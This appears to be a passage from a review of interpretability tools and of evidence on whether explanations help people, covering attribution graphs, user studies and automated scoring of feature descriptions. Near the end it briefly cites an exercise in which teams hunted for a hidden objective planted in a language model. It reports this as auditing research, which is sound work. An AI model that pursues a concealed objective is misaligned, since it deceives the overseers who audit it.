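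Researchers get around this by combining similar features into "supernodes". In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters, so the researchers treat them as one. Even after automatic reduction, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so grouping features takes a lot of work. It also depends on judgment. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

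How a visualization displays a node can matter as much as which nodes it includes. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, they plotted each feature's activity over all two-digit additions. Diagonal lines in a plot mean that the feature depends on the sum, and a regular grid means that it depends on the final digits. The plots revealed many mistakes in labels that the team had based on ordinary text examples. For instance, one feature seemed to represent sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The researchers expect such errors to be worse for features connected with refusing harmful requests, where nobody can plot every possible input.

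The plots also helped the researchers design a test. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself in the last digit. If suppressing the features for the final 9 had likewise made the model add 6 to itself, the answer would have been 92, but it was 91. The results support the idea that the model has a separate path for the final digit, but they don't fully explain how that path works.

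Visualization researchers also have established ways of finding out what a tool should do. In a design study, they examine a real problem that specialists face, build a system for it, check the design and draw lessons for later systems. Subramonyam and Hullman found that in 77% of the papers they surveyed, the researchers had consulted experts about requirements. The CNNVis team, which built a tool for image classifiers, met regularly with six deep learning experts for a year and made three of them co-authors. One expert used the tool to find a problem in a network, then added a component and retrained the network, which reduced its error by 9%.

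Researchers designed Anthropic's interface for their own kind of work, which they know well, so they may have had less need for interviews. An auditor deciding whether a model is safe might need something different, such as a way to see how much of a graph is unexplained error. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model refused a scrambled request for malware, and nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were errors. Nobody could trace the refusal to its source, and a simplified diagram without the errors would have hidden this.

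### Newer tools for circuits

Anthropic released its circuit tracing method as open-source software in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and the website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive viewer for the graphs. Other researchers have since used the software to speed up the manual steps.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model descriptions of the features and asked it to group them into supernodes. They tested this on questions that require an intermediate step, such as working out which state a city is in before naming the state's capital. In 97 of 100 prompts, the language model formed a supernode for the intermediate step. They then annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia text and had another language model pick out interesting ones for people to review.

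Another approach is to test the features with new prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) presents software that selects the most influential nodes of a graph, then measures how active those features are on related prompts, each written to isolate one concept. A feature that responds to a concept in several contexts is easier to label than one seen in a single sentence. A forum post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, describes the method step by step.

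These methods address a bottleneck that Ameisen and colleagues identified, but the results don't yet show that the graphs help people. Patel and colleagues found that their supernodes and ones made by human annotators scored equally well on automatic measures of interpretability. Random networks can score just as high, so this is limited evidence. The 97 correct intermediate steps are stronger evidence, because the researchers knew in advance what the language model should find.

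### Weak evidence for general claims

Visualization research also has problems with evidence. Subramonyam and Hullman gathered 414 papers from VIS and other visualization venues, taking 259 from an earlier survey and 155 from a search that extended it to 2022. Of these, 76 proposed an interactive tool for changing or improving a model, stated its design goals and included some kind of evaluation. Subramonyam and Hullman chose 52 of the 76 and spent two to three hours on each. The 52 include Summit, LSTMVis, Seq2Seq-Vis and the loan system by Cheng and colleagues.

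| Evidence in the paper | Papers out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Case study or usage scenario | 52 |
| Users' opinions of the tool | 34 |
| Someone changed a model or its data after using the tool | 27 |
| The effect of such a change on the model or its training | 19 |
| Users' measured performance | 8 |

All the papers showed that a tool could be useful in at least one situation, real or invented, but few measured how well people performed with it. Most of the tools were meant to improve models, yet over 60% of the papers gave no concrete evidence that the tools had done so. The sample probably looks better than the literature as a whole because it excluded papers with no evaluation.

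Researchers who consulted experts about what a tool should do spoke to between two and 20 of them, and in three papers the experts were the authors themselves. Several teams asked the same experts to help design the tool and then to judge it. Those experts would probably find the tool more useful than an outsider would, because they had already told the designers what they needed.

Another weakness is the reliance on familiar data. Nine papers used ImageNet, the image collection also used for Summit, and others used simpler sets of small pictures or handwritten digits. Subramonyam and Hullman found that researchers often validated a tool by showing that it revealed patterns already known from such data. This is a reasonable first check, but a tool can pass it because its makers designed it, perhaps without noticing, to show what they expected.

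The papers typically describe one to three successful uses and rarely say how many attempts it took to find them. If a tool reveals something useful in only 10% of models, a team that tries it on 20 models still has a 61% chance of finding at least two good examples for a paper. LSTMVis was an exception, reporting that its published examples were chosen from many that had been explored.

Subramonyam and Hullman accept that an exploratory design study can be valuable if it solves one group's problem and is presented as such. They criticize papers for going on to claim that a design improves machine learning in general. They ask authors to report how long a tool takes to learn, the failures and confusion they observed, and the model's performance before and after any change. They also recommend closer partnerships with machine learning and HCI researchers.

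The two researchers' figures depend partly on their judgment. They practised on five papers together and then divided the sample, so usually only one of them classified each paper. Different judgments could change a count by a few papers, but they couldn't plausibly raise the number of papers with measured user performance from eight to a majority.

Circuit tracing has been tested better than most of these tools in some respects. Ameisen and colleagues intervened on the model to test their explanations, evaluated their graphs on 260 varied prompts as well as their chosen examples, and published cases in which the method failed. The evidence for the interface is more typical, coming mainly from case studies by the team that built it. Those researchers already knew a great deal about language models, so their success is weak evidence that an outside safety auditor would reach the right conclusion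 from the same graph.

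## Experiments on whether explanations help people

The most direct way to find out whether an explanation helps is to give it to some people, give others a different one or none, and compare how well they do a task. User studies of any kind are rare in explainability papers at machine learning venues, but a few large experiments exist. The best-known HCI experiments tested simple or simulated models on lay people and data scientists. Machine learning researchers ran the main experiments on the internal units of neural networks.

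### Data scientists and scrambled charts

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, CHI 2020) tested whether data scientists can use popular explanation tools to find faults in a model. Eleven employees of a large technology company each received census data from 1994, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, and one of two tools. One tool displayed a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a user can see, for example, how the prediction changes with age alone. The other tool, SHAP, calculated Shapley values for a more complex model.

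Kaur and colleagues planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed. One participant wrote of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

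The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly less willing to put it into use or more likely to voice suspicions about it. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants rated the model closer to ready than not ready.

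Only 2% to 6% of participants, depending on the chart, accurately described what its main axis measured, and about half did not understand it at all. This is a demanding test, since people can use a thermometer without being able to define temperature. The planted problems and scrambled charts are better evidence, because the tools are partly meant for finding such faults.

Neither part of the research had a group without a tool, so the results show that the tools often failed to prevent mistakes, but not that the tools caused them. People who used the additive model read the charts more accurately and reported less mental effort than SHAP users.

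People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and had less confidence in the model. The link with confidence was weak (a correlation of −0.27), so experience accounted for only about 7% of the variation in confidence. One participant with four years of experience reported no red flags in a scrambled chart.

### Transparent models and unnoticed errors

The effect of transparency is easier to isolate when everyone sees the same predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used this design in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 lay participants recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment.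 In the first two experiments, another group had no model.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-fact formula guessed the predictions much better than the other groups that had a model. The published test statistics imply a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

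Understanding the model did not make people use it better. Participants who saw the two-fact formula followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000 between these groups, so it could have missed a smaller one.

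The test of error detection used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction, even though the formula showed why it was too high. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, found a difference of about 0.3.

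The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is a person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. Again, the simple visible formula had no meaningful advantage over the hidden, more complex one. But people who saw a formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than those in the earlier experiments. They had priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model's predictions, which may have led them to notice the strange layouts.

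Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note that pointed out the unusual layout, and the harm from transparency almost disappeared, so the problem lay at least partly in the interface.

People find more complex models harder to predict. In both of the first two experiments, participants who saw the eight-fact formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what simple models would predict, and how the prediction would change if the input changed slightly. Accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to run the model rose. Attribution graphs of language models, with hundreds of nodes, are far more complicated than anything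 in these experiments.

### Preference and performance

Many studies ask people to predict an AI system's answer from its explanation. This is a proxy for the real task of making a good decision with the system's help. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran both kinds of task with the same material and compared the results.

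Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI system judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the system's answer. In the real task, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw both the system's recommendations and its explanations.

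| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the system's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: correct judgments when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct judgments when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Real task: people who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |

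Preferences reversed between the tasks, and in the real task people preferred and trusted the explanation that left them worse at catching the system's errors. A designer who relied on either trust ratings from the real task or accuracy in the proxy task would have missed the advantage of showing similar meals.

The difference in catching errors rests on few judgments, because each person saw only about three mistakes with each type of explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely cause. The results of the two tasks were also partly consistent, since overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanations in either task.

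The explanations helped on average. Participants judged 46% of the meals correctly on their own, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with both. But the simulated system was right 75% of the time, so people with its help did no better than the system alone.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. The group was small, but the possibility matters for visualization research, which often relies on interviews with people trying out a system. Those people may pay less attention at work and behave quite differently.

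These results are a reason to be cautious about trust as a goal, because an explanation fails if it leads people to trust a model more when it is wrong. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 59% of respondents said their explanations were intended to enhance trust, and as many said the goal was to understand patterns in data.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later studies of language models, explanations led people to trust the models to an appropriate degree in some cases and too much in others. The experiments with apartments and meals show that people can understand an explanation, like it and still make worse decisions with it, but given these mixed results, they don't establish that explanations usually do harm.

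### Pictures of what a unit detects

Mechanistic researchers who study image models need to know what makes each internal unit respond. They often use feature visualization, in which a program starts with a random image and adjusts it until the unit responds strongly. The resulting images often show repeated eyes, fur or wheels. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people learn anything from such images.

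Participants saw up to nine synthetic images that strongly activated a unit and, usually, nine that did the opposite. They then chose which of two photographs would activate the unit more. In another condition, real photographs that had extreme effects on the unit replaced the synthetic images. The network was InceptionV1, which Hohman and colleagues also used for Summit, and the synthetic images came from a method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017.

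Ten people took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without either, they did little better than guessing. If people guess whenever they don't know the answer, an accuracy of p means that they know it in this share of cases:

k = 2p − 1

Participants knew the answer 64% of the time with synthetic images and 84% of the time with photographs. They also made each choice nearly four seconds faster with photographs. Summit shows synthetic images first, so it may hide the more useful kind of image.

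A second experiment, with 23 people, confirmed the advantage of photographs and compared lay people with experts. The two groups did not differ significantly, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference, and anyone familiar with this type of image network could count as an expert. Units that the researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier for participants than randomly chosen ones.

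*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to compare nine networks. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The larger networks were no easier to interpret, even though they have room to give each feature its own unit. When the explanations were photographs, workers were about 80% accurate for every network, and no network scored higher than InceptionV1, the oldest.

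Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two photographs in each question came from the extremes of activation. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder by using images from around the 99th percentile instead. Accuracy dropped sharply when the explanations were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images, which showed that people had learned what activates a unit most strongly but much less about its ordinary behaviour.

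This result is a warning for anyone who names a unit after looking at its strongest examples. It doesn't apply directly to sparse autoencoders, whose features are not single units. But Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether rarely active units are easier for people to interpret, and found no meaningful relationship. That is some reason to test the assumption that sparse features are understandable.

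Both projects came from machine learning researchers in Tübingen, not from HCI, and borrowed their method from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception. They count against the claim that machine learning researchers ignore human evidence about model internals. Such experiments can settle the narrow question of whether people can predict a unit's response, but neither project tested whether that ability helps anyone find a fault in a network.

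### Automated scoring of feature descriptions

Experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, like the one OpenAI trained on GPT-4, would cost about $57 million. Researchers therefore use language models in place of human judges.

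OpenAI researchers introduced the standard procedure in 2023 for single neurons, and Hoagy Cunningham's team soon applied it to sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They measured a feature's activation on every word or word fragment in up to 50,000 short passages and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They showed GPT-4 five of the passages with the strongest activations and asked it to describe what the feature responds to. GPT-3.5 then received the description and ten new passages, five with strong activations and five chosen at random, and predicted the activation at each position. The score is the correlation between the predicted values p and the actual values a:

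r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

The bars indicate averages, and the sums run over all positions in the text. Suppose a feature's actual activations on five words are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6, and the model predicts 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0. The model identifies one of the two active words and scores 0.75. Halving every prediction would leave the score unchanged, because a correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal.

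Other procedures replace the exact prediction with a simpler choice. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a language model uses the description to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. The difficulty depends on which inactive passages the researchers include. Given the description "words about loans", the model can easily tell a passage on missed payments from a recipe, even if the feature responds only to missed payments.

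*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) deals with this by adding inactive passages on which a similar feature is active. The vague description would then probably fail, because the test might include passages about approved loans. The method also draws examples from both weak and strong activations, which addresses the problem Zimmermann and colleagues found in vision. One language model writes the descriptions and another judges them, and the researchers then repeat the test with the roles reversed.

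Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that details of the procedure account for much of the difference between scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about shortcuts in the structure of the test data. For instance, if active passages always ended with the important word and inactive ones did not, a judge could pass without using the description. One simple check is to score a random baseline, as *Jumping Ahead* (2024) did by applying the procedure to a sparse autoencoder with random weights.

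Automated tests can also give higher scores to a machine's work than to a person's. Patel and colleagues compared their automatic groupings of features with human ones on 15 attribution graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and tried to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time for human groupings, 81% for automatic groupings of similar size, and 93% for much larger automatic groups.

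This does not show that the automatic groupings were better, because the software grouped features by their written descriptions and the test checked whether those descriptions matched. People can also group features by what they do in a particular graph, as Anthropic's researchers did with the "digital" features in the acronym example. Such a group could score poorly on a test based only on descriptions. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that people use much more context than their software did, and that its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture the known mechanism.

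An automated score measures whether a language model can use a description to predict when a feature will be active in text like the text tested. This is useful for discarding bad descriptions from a list of millions. However, it doesn't directly test whether a description helps a person make a decision, because prediction is a proxy task and a language model takes the person's place. A language model may understand a description that a person finds confusing, or recognise a pattern that no person would. The score also doesn't measure whether the feature affects the behaviour of the model being studied, which requires an intervention to test, or whether the feature reflects anything that model learned.

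Researchers could close part of this gap by asking people a sample of the same questions. If human and automated scores agreed on a few hundred features, the automated scores for the rest would be more credible. But Borowski and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which automated measures of explanation quality did not match people's rankings. Zimmermann and colleagues published their participants' answers so that others could develop automated measures and check them against human results.

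### People using tools for model internals

Controlled experiments with people who use sparse autoencoders or circuit graphs are hard to find. The closest recent example tested two older methods, the logit lens and activation patching, on beginners. Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens, a web page that displays a language model's internal states as a grid, with a row for each word or word fragment and a column for each layer. Each cell uses the logit lens to show the words closest to the model's state at that point. Users can perform activation patching by dragging a cell from one prompt to another.

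In the main example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When a user drags a cell from the word "Tower" in a similar prompt about the Eiffel Tower into this prompt, the answer changes to "Paris". This shows that the copied state carries enough information about the location to change the answer.

Lincroft and colleagues compared two groups of non-experts: 32 people who used PatchLens and 29 who used Transformer Explainer, a popular teaching tool that shows how the parts of a small language model work. They found no clear difference on a knowledge test at the end, and report neither an advantage nor equivalence. Groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

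Behaviour differed much more. Twenty-one PatchLens users wrote their own prompts, compared with one Transformer Explainer user. PatchLens users also reported less mental effort. Writing prompts suggests interest but doesn't show that people drew correct conclusions from the answers.

An earlier workshop suggests that drawing conclusions is harder than finding interesting patterns. Lincroft and colleagues had 13 philosophy graduate students try the logit lens on questions of their own. Ten completed the exercise, and nine of those found something that looked interesting. One student saw signs of a gender stereotype in the middle layers but was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". It is also hard to draw firm conclusions from visualization papers that present one or two successful examples.

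Visualization researchers have also begun to build interfaces for newer methods. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for examining models that sort texts into categories. It shows passages that activate a feature, lets users try their own text, and displays how the model's predictions and errors change with the feature. To test whether the tool helps, researchers could plant a fault in a classifier and compare how often people find it with the feature display and with only a list of the model's errors.

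Alignment researchers used a similar idea in 2025, when Marks and colleagues had teams look for a hidden objective in a language model. This exercise is much closer to a real safety audit than a knowledge test is, because the participants have a practical task and the organisers know the answer. It is also evidence against the claim that the alignment community never tests its methods on people. To measure what interpretability adds, organisers need comparable teams with and without it, because a team may find the objective by questioning the model or reading its training data. They also need more than a few teams, or differences in skill can hide the effect of the tools.

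### Lay users and expert researchers

The HCI results may not apply to people who study neural networks for a living. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues deliberately chose lay people, and Buçinca and colleagues recruited online workers who spent about ten minutes on the real task. Only about a fifth of the 53 papers that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed had participants with a background in AI. An interpretability researcher who spends an hour or two on one attribution graph is unlikely to miss something because they were distracted by eight numbers on a screen.

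Effort may matter more than expertise. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often avoid thinking hard about an explanation unless the task forces them to. Researchers who investigate a mechanism have to think about it, much like participants in a proxy task. But a safety auditor who must review hundreds of flagged answers before a deadline may accept a plausible summary, just as people accepted the list of ingredients.

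The experiment by Kaur and colleagues is the most relevant to experts, because its participants were data scientists with machine learning experience who still made up plausible explanations for scrambled charts. Interpretability researchers are similarly tempted when they name a feature after reading a few passages. Unlike the data scientists, they can intervene on the feature and check whether the model behaves as they would expect from the name. This protects them only if they run the intervention and would accept a negative result.

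The same design would work on attribution graphs. Researchers could show experienced colleagues some graphs with correct feature labels and others with labels swapped between features, then ask what each graph shows and how confident they are. If most of them noticed the swaps, that would be good evidence that experts read the graphs critically. If they explained the swapped graphs just as confidently, case studies that rely on a researcher's reading of the labels would need much stronger support from interventions.
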